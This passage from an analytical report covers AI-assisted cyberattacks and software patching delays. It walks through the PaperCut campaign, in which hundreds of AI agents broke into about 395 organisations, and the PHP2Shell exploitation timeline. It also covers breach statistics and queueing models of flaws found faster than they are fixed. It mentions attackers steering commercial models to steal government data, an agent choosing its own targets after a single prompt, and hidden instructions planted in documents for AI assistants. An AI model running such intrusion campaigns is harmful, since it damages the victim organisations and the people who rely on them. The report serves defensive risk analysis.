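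Someone with a capable model may never use it to attack, because they lack a motive or fear arrest. Fear of arrest can also lead attackers to choose a different target rather than give up the attack. Maschmeyer notes that small hacking groups typically attack foreign organisations, because the police there cannot reach them.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it issued emergency patches for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began working on the flaws four days later. The security company GreyNoise, which places decoy machines on the internet to observe attacks, had been watching one of this attacker's servers since early July and reconstructed the campaign almost minute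 by minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full administrative control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The full campaign starts and breaks into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | The total passes 223 PaperCut systems |
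| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign |

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, which ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The operation took 49 hours, including the time to develop the exploits.

Published victim counts differ because some count installations and others count organisations. The attacker entered 440 PaperCut installations, and GreyNoise identified 395 organisations as owners. The second number is lower because some organisations had more than one installation and GreyNoise could not trace the owners of 15 installations. The victims were in 48 countries, and nearly half of the installations belonged to the education sector, probably because so many schools use PaperCut.

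Breaking in was much easier than taking full control of a network. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 installations but gained full control at only 12 organisations, in between 5 and 144 minutes. Elsewhere the attacker sometimes did nothing with a new victim for days, so the attacker may have been limited more by attention than by access. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but still broke into a few organisations in listed countries.

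The main wave came five days after the patches, the same interval as in the timing model's fast-attacker example, though owners may respond faster to an emergency patch than that example assumes. The attacker also did not need the best model available. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had done worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, and GLM-5.3 had just come out. Mass attacks on a known flaw seem to require capability well below the frontier.

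### Faster attacks by familiar means

Maschmeyer argues that AI has so far made attackers more efficient but not much more effective. He defines effectiveness as reliably getting into the systems an attacker wants, achieving the intended result there and avoiding detection. AI models are good at finding patterns, which helps defenders detect intrusions, but he considers them poor at the deception that difficult attacks require. In the Chinese operation of 2025, the hackers relied almost entirely on well-known tools, and most of their attempts failed. Early in 2026, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to take 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, a group without AI had taken more than 15 times as much data.

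The PaperCut campaign mostly supports this view. The attacker exploited flaws that others had already used, and an ordinary web firewall stopped the attack in at least one case. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) reports that ordinary good configuration was enough to stop another campaign, in which an agent chose its own targets after a single human prompt.

However, Maschmeyer was writing in April 2026, and most of his evidence dated from before early 2025. He doubted that language models could reliably produce original exploits, but in joint British and American tests in July, the best models built the most serious kind in about half of the tasks. His broader claim about deception may still hold, since the models did not have to deceive anyone in those tests.

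As in the timing model, speed alone can favour attackers, even if they use only familiar methods. Maschmeyer is optimistic only if patching gets faster, and he expects small organisations with weak defences to suffer most.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. The companies had reason to be careful, but those tests did not establish how much the models would help. Uplift trials are designed to measure this, but RAND's hacking experiments suggest that the results of such trials can go out of date within months. A finding that a 2025 chatbot gave little help with biology might not hold for a 2026 agent. It could still hold, because an agent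 can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but a person still has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

Open-weight models have acquired scientific knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91% of a set of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, compared with 91 to 96% for the leading closed models. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate, and a model can do well on exam questions without being much help in a laboratory.

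The cyber lag is not a safe estimate for biology. AISI says its results do not extend to other capabilities, and the largest developers, who usually encounter a danger first, may not do so in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that some specialised biological models need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. A small group could therefore develop a dangerous capability without any warning from a larger developer. Having a better model might not help defenders enough either, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

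The wait $G$ is probably much longer for biological attackers, but it is harder to measure than the hours in GreyNoise's timeline because a responsible experiment has to stop well short of making a weapon.

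## How long software patches take

Before a software patch can protect anyone, somebody has to find the flaw, report it, write a fix and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to test the fix, install it and check that it worked. Attackers can exploit the flaw during any of these seven stages, but adoption lag covers only the last three.

### From discovery to verification

Patching the PHP2Shell flaws had problems at several of these stages. An estimated 70% of websites run PHP. The flaws dated back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, and let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

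AI has shortened the time it takes to find software flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers found PHP2Shell in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a similar flaw in the core code of WordPress, which hundreds of millions of websites use. The search took about ten hours and cost $25 in computing, far less than exploit brokers, who buy undisclosed flaws, would have paid for the result. Attackers can run the same search, so cheap discovery speeds up attackers as well as defenders.

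The finder of a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, and everyone involved keeps it secret until a patch is ready, a period called an embargo. A report can stall if the maintainers are overworked or don't see how serious the bug is. According to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, a post-mortem on PHP2Shell found that the bug was known two years earlier and that PHP's small team of maintainers knew of it before the public did. Two years is far longer than most organisations take to install a patch once it is ready. The danger may not have been obvious, though, since people can know about a bug without knowing that it lets someone take over a server.

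Maintainers then write the fix. AI can draft one quickly, but somebody has to check that it works in every version still in use. PHP's developers fixed four versions, 8.2 to 8.5, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists source-code fixes for three older ones. Anyone running an older version had to upgrade or rely on a third party.

*PHP2Shell*, by the software developer Michael Tsai (2026), quotes a Malwarebytes notice saying that PHP scheduled its patched release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. For many machines this was only the first of several releases, because hosting companies and operating system makers supply PHP to their own customers and had to package the fix too. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and corporate appliances. Their owners have to wait for a fix from the manufacturer, which may have stopped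 issuing updates years ago.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers. People were sharing demonstration exploits within hours of the WordPress patch, and attacks began less than two days after it came out.

Next, each organisation tests the patch on its own systems. A website written for an old version of PHP may stop working under a new one, and Arghire reports that many servers were running outdated versions. AI can write tests and look for incompatible code, but someone still has to decide whether the update is safe for a live shop or a hospital. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that how quickly an organisation can respond may depend heavily on its size.

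Installing a patch may take minutes, but administrators often have to wait for approval and a maintenance window. Automatic updates can remove much of that wait where the software supports them.

Checking that a server is patched can be difficult. A fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still gives its PHP version as 8.3.6, although PHP itself fixed the flaws in 8.3.36, according to sonic0002's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Ubuntu adds security fixes to the older version without changing the main version number, so a patched server can look vulnerable. Mistaking a vulnerable server for a patched one is more dangerous, and it can happen because a server with the new files on its disk can keep running the old code in memory until someone restarts it. A successful installation also doesn't show whether an attacker got in earlier. Laracraft's *PHP2Shell*, a guide for administrators,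 includes a script that looks for the few traces an attempt leaves behind.

### Remediation times in 2025

There is little sign so far that AI has shortened the last three stages. The best data come from the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual breach study, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. Its patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations and concern known exploited vulnerabilities, the flaws that CISA lists because attackers have used them. Organisations should be quickest to patch these flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the main results.

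| Measure | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a listed flaw on all affected systems | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of listed flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median number of listed flaws an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

Over the same period, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, which made exploits the most common way in.

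The 43-day figure probably understates how long patching took, because it most likely covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed. If those were only 26% of the total, a median over all these flaws would be much longer.

Qualys, a company that scans its customers' machines for unpatched software, gave Verizon more than a billion records. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as one instance. Its survival curves show the share of instances still unpatched each day after CISA lists the flaw. A curve falls steeply when organisations are patching quickly and flattens when they have almost stopped.

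*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi) reports that 35% of instances were still open on day 28 of the 2025 curve, compared with 27% a year earlier. The curve flattens at about 9%, or roughly 47 million instances that nobody is likely to fix soon. That share is close to the one in the timing model's long-tail example, where a tenth of systems never got the patch.

Organisations fell behind in 2025 even though they patched more than in 2024. The total number of instances grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Abbasi's percentages imply that organisations had closed about 216 million of them by day 28 in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60%. The number still open on day 28 more than doubled, from about 80 million to 184 million. Organisations also closed 30% more instances before CISA listed the flaw, but the share closed that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

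Some of the growth may be due to Qualys scanning more machines. The median number of flaws per organisation in Verizon's data rose by about 45%, a large increase but well below 78%.

Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure, unchanged from the year before, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. Both can be right, because Qualys times each machine separately and Verizon waits for the last one. Suppose that an organisation has 20 affected machines and patches each at a constant rate with a median of 9 days. If the machines are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 have the patch by day $t$ is

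$$\left(1-2^{-t/9}\right)^{20},$$

which reaches one half on about day 44. The close match with Verizon's figure is a coincidence, since real organisations differ in size and often patch many machines together. But the last machine can easily take several times as long as the typical one, and an attacker may need only one to get in.

Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's study, concludes that telling people to patch faster has become pointless. "We have reached the speed of light," he said, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40% of instances of vulnerabilities in the first week after detection. He therefore wants organisations to prioritise what they patch and to limit what an intruder can reach, for instance by dividing a network into separate parts.

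The comparison to the speed of light is doubtful, because organisations raised their output by more than half in a year, so there was no fixed ceiling on how much they could patch. The typical delay for each instance stayed the same, but the records come mostly from organisations where people still approve and schedule each change, so they cannot show how fast a more automated process would be. Abbasi thinks that automation is the only way to close the gap, but Qualys sells automation and has a commercial interest in that view.

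### What a negative time to exploit means

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023, then to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative time means the first known attack came before the patch. Recent AI cannot explain most of the fall, because it happened before 2024. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

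An average of −7 days does not mean that attackers usually strike a week before the patch. A few very early attacks can pull a mean down a long way. In 2026 a hosting company saw attempts to exploit cPanel, a program for managing web servers, about 64 days before the public warning, as webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports. Suppose that attackers first exploit four flaws ten days after their patches and a fifth flaw 64 days before its patch. The mean is

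$$\frac{4\times 10-64}{5}=-4.8\ \text{days},$$

although owners had ten days to install four of the five patches.

The average also leaves out every flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, so it doesn't measure how likely a newly announced flaw is to be attacked. And it depends on the earliest attack investigators have found. If they later discover an earlier one, the measured time to exploit falls, even though attackers have not become faster.

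Defenders can only stop attacks that come before the patch by finding the flaw first, keeping the system off the open internet, or detecting the intruder. Prompt patching still matters for these flaws, because more attackers usually follow. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all attacked before their patches came out. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before the patch, and three more did so afterwards.

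Mandiant's −7 days and Verizon's 43 days measure different things, so the 50-day difference between them is not an estimate of how long a typical organisation is exposed.

| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | CISA-listed flaws at each organisation | Flaws that attackers exploited |
| Clock starts | When the organisation detects the flaw | When the patch comes out |
| Clock stops | When the last affected system is fixed | At the first known attack on anyone |
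| Statistic | Median | Mean |

Attackers may first use a flaw weeks before they try it against a particular organisation, if they ever do. To calculate that organisation's actual exposure, researchers would need to know when it patched each flaw and when attackers started trying that flaw against it.

### PHP2Shell in October 2026

For PHP2Shell, security companies recorded much of the race as it happened, although several of them later revised what they had said.

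| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Earliest known attempt, on an Amazon decoy machine |
| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | First suspicious request to OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled release of PHP's emergency fixes |
| 22 October | Analysts report attempts on a large scale |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaks into firewalls that use PHP |
| 26 October | CISA confirms exploitation; attempts exceed 5,100 in one hour |
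| 29 October | First public reports of break-ins at real organisations |
| 23 November | News of a related flaw, phpAfterShell |

Details of the vulnerability leaked before the fix was ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Closing a site protects it immediately without a patch, but most organisations can do this only for a short time. Some administrators hoped that switching off one PHP feature would be enough, but Gina Peter Banyard, a core developer of PHP, replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

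None of this could have helped on 17 October, when hardly anyone knew that the flaws existed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports an attempt that day, which CJ Moses, who runs security at Amazon, disclosed five days later. The attacker may have had leaked details or found the flaws independently. Several security companies also saw attempts before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). OffSeq saw its first about 16 hours before the fix. Its decoys only record requests and cannot be broken into, so they can't show whether the exploits worked.

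By 23 October the operators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the PHP2Shell attacks, and the company VulnCheck had bypassed ASLR, a standard protection that places data at unpredictable positions in memory. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in. By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. One researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys he had deliberately made easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency was related to PHP2Shell. As of the afternoon of 26 October, there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass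 attacks remain elusive*.

Some attacks had already happened by then. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 29 October 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream uncovered. The attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 that suited the exploit, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these, the attacker only installed a way to return later. On the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, the attacker probably also reached passwords and a full list of users. Dream found traces of the AI models DeepSeek and Kimi and of the coding tool Claude Code. CISA declined to comment on Dream's findings. Separately, GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations.

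The time to exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore −4 days if a failed attempt counts, but about +2 days if the attack has to succeed against a real target. A two-day lead gives appliance owners little time, as the firewall campaign shows, because they may have to wait for the manufacturer to adapt PHP's fix.

The difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably explains why there was no mass exploitation. The public exploits did not work, according to Sanabria, and most attackers would have had to adapt an exploit to each kind of target. PaperCut was much easier to exploit, and a single attacker used it to break into hundreds of organisations in two days. Two security companies, Calif and Trail of Bits, built working exploits for PHP2Shell but kept them private. Trail of Bits' chief executive said his company's exploit worked against ordinary servers with standard protections on.

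In December, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of known victims is weak evidence that it had. Administrators had to decide how quickly to patch before anyone knew how hard the flaws would be to exploit, and their hurry may partly explain why so few attacks succeeded. If Trail of Bits' exploit or one like it had leaked in the first week, unpatched servers would have been in far more danger.

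The work continued after the emergency patch. The Hacker News reported that two days later PHP warned of another possible way to run code on a server. It said PHP considered this route unlikely to be used and recommended a change of settings instead of releasing a second emergency fix. A month after that came phpAfterShell, which Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, describes as a new way to reach the same kind of attack. Administrators who had taken all the right steps in October could therefore still have more work in November.

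### Rumours and embargoes

An embargo gives maintainers time to write a fix before attackers know what to look for. It used to work even after a vague leak, because someone who heard only that a program had a serious flaw still had to search a lot of code to find it.

In August 2026 the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy reported that this was no longer enough protection, because his AI agents could find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch was available. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him and the programmer Simon Willison, who adds that discovery this fast seems incompatible with how open-source projects now handle embargoes.

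Open-source projects are especially vulnerable to agents that can find a flaw from a hint. Anyone can read the code, and much of the discussion is public, so an agent that hears a rumour of a flaw can start searching immediately. A change to the code can also hint at a flaw. Projects also give advance notice of flaws to outsiders, such as the companies that package the software for Linux, and each additional person who knows could leak the information.

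A project can respond by telling fewer people, writing the fix in a private copy of the code and publishing it as soon as it is ready. But a shorter embargo moves some of the delay to after the release. If hosting companies and appliance makers first hear of a flaw when everyone else does, their customers wait longer for a patch while attackers have the details. Announcing the release time in advance lets administrators have staff ready, as PHP's schedule did, but attackers also learn which program to search.

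Madhavapeddy's account describes one expert's experience, and someone else with the same rumour might do worse. Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on 26 October that the industry had been spending its AI budgets on PHP2Shell for almost a week, and by then had the patch to study, but that reliable attacks on arbitrary servers had still not appeared. A rumour is most dangerous when the flaw behind it is easy to exploit, because an agent that finds the flaw can attack almost at once.

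## When flaws are found faster than they are fixed

PHP2Shell had much of the security industry's attention for a week. Most flaws get far less, because the people who could fix them are busy with other flaws. The basic timing model treats each flaw separately and so leaves out this competition for staff. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can account for it. Each flaw joins the queue when it appears and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it.

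Yun and colleagues count the open flaws at regular intervals. If $N(t)$ flaws are open at time $t$, then

$$N(t+1) = \max\{0,\; N(t) + V(t) - P(t) - X(t)\},$$

where $V(t)$ is the number of new flaws in that interval, $P(t)$ the number that defenders patch and $X(t)$ the number that attackers exploit. An exploited flaw leaves the queue because the model counts only the first successful attack on each one.

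Queues become much longer as the workload approaches capacity. In the simplest queue, where flaws arrive at random at an average rate $\gamma$ and one team patches them at an average rate $\mu$, a flaw stays unpatched for an average of $1/(\mu-\gamma)$ after it arrives. If the team can patch ten flaws a week, that average is half a week when eight arrive each week and ten weeks when 9.9 arrive. At ten or more a week, the wait grows without limit. Such models are better for showing relationships than for forecasting, because nobody has measured most of their parameters and researchers usually choose illustrative values.

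### The critical speed-up

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, asks how much faster an organisation can find flaws before its staff can no longer keep up. Let $U$ be the number of undiscovered flaws in a system and $\lambda$ the share of them that ordinary testing finds each month. Faghani calculates $\lambda$ from the size of the system's attack surface, the effort that goes into searching and the quality of the tests. Let $p$ be the share of findings that are real and need action, $k$ the factor by which AI speeds up discovery, and $\mu$ the number of flaws that staff can fix each month. The backlog stays bounded only if

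$$p\,k\,\lambda\,U < \mu, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k < k_{\rm crit} = \frac{\mu}{p\,\lambda\,U}.$$

An organisation that now has 20 findings a month to act on and can fix 30 has a critical speed-up of 1.5. $p$ is one of the few of these quantities with some data behind it, and it varies widely. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the confirmed share ranges from about 5% of the reports sent in 2025 to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, to 97% at the encryption company wolfSSL.

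The critical speed-up applies only while $U$ stays roughly constant, and faster discovery uses up the pool of undiscovered flaws. If developers introduce $\eta$ new flaws a month, the pool changes at the rate

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - k\lambda U.$$

(Faghani also subtracts flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, such as when a company retires old software.) The speed-up, $k$, determines the size of the initial surge. However large $k$ is, the number of flaws found each month, $k\lambda U$, eventually settles at $\eta$, the rate at which developers introduce new flaws.

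Suppose a system starts with 1,000 undiscovered flaws and no backlog. Ordinary testing finds 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month, and every finding needs action. If AI then makes discovery five times faster, findings rise from 20 to 100 a month, while staff can still fix only 30. The outcome depends on $\eta$.

| New flaws introduced each month | Findings each month, eventually | Largest backlog | Backlog clears after |
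|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 366, after 13 months | 37 months |
| 20 | 20 | 492, after 21 months | 80 months |
| 35 | 35 | Keeps growing | Never |

Even in the best of these cases, the organisation has a backlog of known, unfixed flaws for about three years. Faster discovery can eventually make software safer, but it can first create a long period in which anyone who sees the list of known flaws has many to attack.

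Overload can also make people worse at deciding what to fix first. Faghani models triage quality as $1/(1+g(L-1))$ when $L$, the ratio of findings to triage capacity, is above one. The constant $g$ sets how sensitive triage is to overload. If $g$ is 1 and twice as many findings arrive as staff can assess, quality halves and exposure doubles. The formula is an assumption, but it is plausible that overload worsens triage, since staff may have to assess many trivial flaws before they reach a serious one.

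Open-source projects are especially likely to be overloaded. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that AI can increase the number of reports very quickly, while volunteers' time, funding and capacity to release fixes do not grow automatically. According to Lbath and colleagues, by November 2026 maintainers had fixed 5% of the reports that Anthropic had sent them directly (165 of 3,216) and 25% of the 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. Maintainers had fixed between 58% and 94% of the reports from small, curated programmes. The comparison is rough, because the programmes differ in their targets and in how long maintainers have had to respond. Low fix rates for bulk reports also predate AI. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux developers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated testing system, within 90 days.

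Companies can handle more findings when they search their own code. Lbath and colleagues report that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after they did this. Each vendor employed both the people who found the flaws and the people who could fix them, so $k$ and $\mu$ rose together.

### When one break-in leads to another

An attacker who enters one system can often use its passwords and connections to reach others. Faghani combines the queue with a model of this spread, similar to models of epidemics. The strength of the route from system $i$ to system $j$ is

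$$M_{ij} = w_{ij}\,(1-S_{ij})\,\big(1-e^{-\zeta B_j}\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $S_{ij}$ is the share of it that segmentation blocks, and $B_j$ is the number of known, unfixed flaws on system $j$. Segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The constant $\zeta$ sets how quickly additional flaws make a system easier to enter. For a fixed backlog, a small intrusion dies out if

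$$\kappa\,\rho(M) < \delta,$$

where $\kappa$ is the overall rate of spread, $1/\delta$ is the average time before defenders contain a break-in, and $\rho(M)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of routes. If the inequality is reversed, the intrusion grows.

When all systems have equally strong connections, $\rho(M)$ is the combined strength of the routes out of one system. Suppose each system has five connections of strength 0.2, there is no segmentation, and the backlog term is 0.5. Then $\rho(M)$ is 0.5. If $\kappa$ is 1 per week and defenders take two and a half weeks to contain a break-in, $\delta$ is 0.4, so the intrusion spreads. Segmentation that blocks 60% of every connection lowers $\rho(M)$ to 0.2, and halving the backlog lowers it to 0.29. Either change would stop the spread.

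Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can be more effective than faster fixing in networks with a few highly connected hubs. But in the paper's results for such a network, faster fixing reduces risk more than segmentation does when AI makes discovery eight times faster. Risk in the table is the share of systems that attackers control at the end, weighted by importance.

| Defence | Average backlog | Risk | Cascade size |
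|---|---|---|---|
| Connections weakened by 60% | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Fixing capacity doubled | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

Cascade size was 0.838 without either defence, so segmentation was also the weaker of the two at limiting the spread, which is its purpose. The formula for $M_{ij}$ suggests this is because doubling the fixing capacity weakens the routes between systems almost as much as segmentation does, and also leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit from outside. The simulation sets $\zeta$ at 0.55, and at the average backlogs in the table, doubling the fixing capacity reduces the formula's last factor by about 57%.

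These results come from 260 invented systems, so they do not show which defence a hospital should buy. They also do not test the threshold. It leaves out direct attacks from outside and assumes that defenders eventually contain each break-in, but under the simulation's formula as printed, a compromised system never recovers. Segmentation might perform better in a simulation that included recovery.

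### Equal acceleration and flow balance

In a small example, Yun and colleagues find that successful attacks quadruple when attackers and defenders both become four times faster. Five flaws arrive per unit of time, and defenders can patch at most 2.5. Attackers exploit flaws at a rate proportional to the number open. AI then quadruples arrivals and attacks, in one case with a matching increase in patching and in the other without.

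In the long run, as many flaws must leave the queue as enter it, and a flaw leaves only when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. The number exploited is therefore at least the number that enter minus the number defenders can patch.

| Case | Flaws arriving | Most that defenders can patch | Fewest exploits possible | Published exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
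| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI on the attacking side only | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |

All three published figures are below the minimum. Simulating the queue in discrete steps does not explain the difference. The only irregularity in the paper's update rule is that the queue cannot fall below zero. When that limit applies, the rule counts departures of flaws that were not there, so patches and exploits add up to more than the arrivals, and any error would make the number of exploits too high. Elsewhere the paper calculates patches by subtracting exploits from arrivals. Doing the same here gives 2.94 patches in the first case, although defenders can make only 2.5. A simulation that discarded flaws when the queue was full could produce numbers like these, but the paper says that its queue has no upper limit.

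The paper's conclusions still hold after the correction. When both attackers and defenders use AI, the queue levels off at the same length, about 100 open flaws, but exploits quadruple. When only attackers use AI, the queue levels off at about 175 and exploits rise sevenfold, more than the published increase of 6.4 times.

### Flaws that stay open for years

Yun and colleagues also fitted a queue to their 4,410 open-source flaws, which date from December 2016 to May 2024. They divided the record into ten periods and gave each its own arrival pattern, repair times and capacity. On a standard measure of mismatch, where zero is perfect, the fitted queue scored 0.107, almost the same as the 0.106 for a simulation that drew directly from the raw data. The fit shows that a queue can reproduce how the backlog varied, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict the future, because ten sets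 of parameters were adjusted to the same data. The records contain no attacks, so they test only the defenders' half of the model.

Repair times in these data have a heavy tail, which means that the longer a flaw has been open, the longer it will probably stay open. The share of flaws still open after $s$ days falls roughly as $s^{-\alpha}$, and Yun and colleagues estimate that $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2.

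The median is a poor summary of such delays. For example, the share of flaws still open after $s$ days could be $(1+s/73)^{-1.5}$, which has a median of about 43 days, or flaws could be fixed at a constant rate that gives the same median.

| | Constant rate | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Still open after 43 days | 50% | 50% |
| Still open after 180 days | 5.5% | 15% |
| Still open after one year | 0.3% | 7% |
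| Still open after two years | Almost none | 3% |
| Average time open | 62 days | 146 days |

Yun and colleagues prove that these delays also give the backlog a long memory. If flaws arrive at random at rate $\lambda$ and $F(s)$ is the share that leave within $s$ days, then the covariance between the backlog now and the backlog $h$ days later is

$$\lambda\int_h^\infty \big(1-F(s)\big)\,ds,$$

which is also the average number of flaws that are open on both dates. If one flaw arrives each day, a constant rate gives an average backlog of 62 flaws, and hardly any of them are still there a year later. The heavy tail gives a backlog of 146, and about 60 of them are still there a year later. A burst of AI discoveries could therefore add to an organisation's risk for years, even if its median repair time returned to normal within weeks.

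Defenders can reduce the backlog somewhat by shifting effort to the times when the backlog is largest. In a simulation using real arrival data, an algorithm that learned to do this reduced the average backlog from 268 flaws to 147 with the same total patching effort. Real organisations may gain less, since they cannot always move staff time from quiet months to busy ones.

### When attackers attract more attackers

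A queue that counts one exploit per flaw leaves out mass campaigns such as the one against PaperCut. Cosandal and colleagues model the attackers as a branching process, in which each attacker working on a flaw randomly attracts others at rate $r$, perhaps because news or exploit code spreads. Each carries out an exploit at rate $\theta$ and then leaves. The number of attackers therefore tends to grow at the rate $r-\theta$ until the defender patches the flaw.

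The defender finds each flaw at rate $d$, then puts it in a queue where flaws arrive at rate $\gamma$ and the team patches at rate $\mu$. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

$$r-\theta < d \qquad\text{and}\qquad r-\theta < \mu-\gamma.$$

Attackers must multiply at a rate below both the defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity, so extra patching cannot compensate for slow discovery. If discovery and patching cost the same, the best way to divide a fixed total $d+\mu$ is to set $d=\mu-\gamma$.

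The expectation can be infinite without every flaw leading to endless attacks, because a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that they raise the average without limit. Real attackers run out of victims or lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which interest fades, and the number of attackers eventually falls even if nobody patches.

They report that doubling both sides' abilities can break the condition for a finite average. In their example, AI speeds up only some of the rates. They double the rates at which attackers first find a flaw and attract others, and the defender's discovery and patching rates. They hold constant the rate at which flaws arrive, $\gamma$, and the rate at which each attacker carries out an exploit, $\theta$.

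| | Attacker growth | Defender's discovery | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Their twofold speed-up | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| Every rate doubled | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Attacker growth more than triples in their version because $r$ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while $\theta$ stays at 0.25. If every rate doubles instead, both sides of each inequality double, so the condition is unchanged. Each flaw still leads to 34 exploits on average in that case, but twice as many flaws arrive.

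Security breaks down here because $\theta$ stays constant. If $\theta$ doubles too and only $\gamma$ stays fixed, the average falls to about 7, because attackers leave sooner and the patching queue has more spare capacity. AI does make exploitation faster, as the PaperCut attacker showed, so there is little reason to hold $\theta$ constant. The assumption that an attacker leaves after one exploit is also doubtful when software agents can move straight on to the next victim. Still, the example shows that "equal acceleration" is ambiguous without specifying which steps accelerate.

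### Making an attack unprofitable

Attackers may also give up if finding a flaw costs more than it earns. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first. The defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the damage after a break-in, and the attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. The paper covers attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions in a document that an AI assistant reads, but the economics could apply to other software.

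Let $f$ be the rate at which the defender finds and removes a flaw, and $w$ the rate at which the defender ends a break-in. The attacker earns $v$ for each unit of time inside, finds flaws at a rate $g$ per unit of effort, and pays $c$ for each unit of effort. Searching is not worth the attacker's while when

$$f\,w \ge \frac{v\,g}{c}.$$

Otherwise the chance of a break-in is $1-\sqrt{fwc/(vg)}$. In the main numerical example, $f$, $w$, $g$ and $c$ start at 1 and $v$ is 4, so the chance is one half. If AI cuts the attacker's costs to a quarter and the defender does nothing, the chance rises to three quarters.

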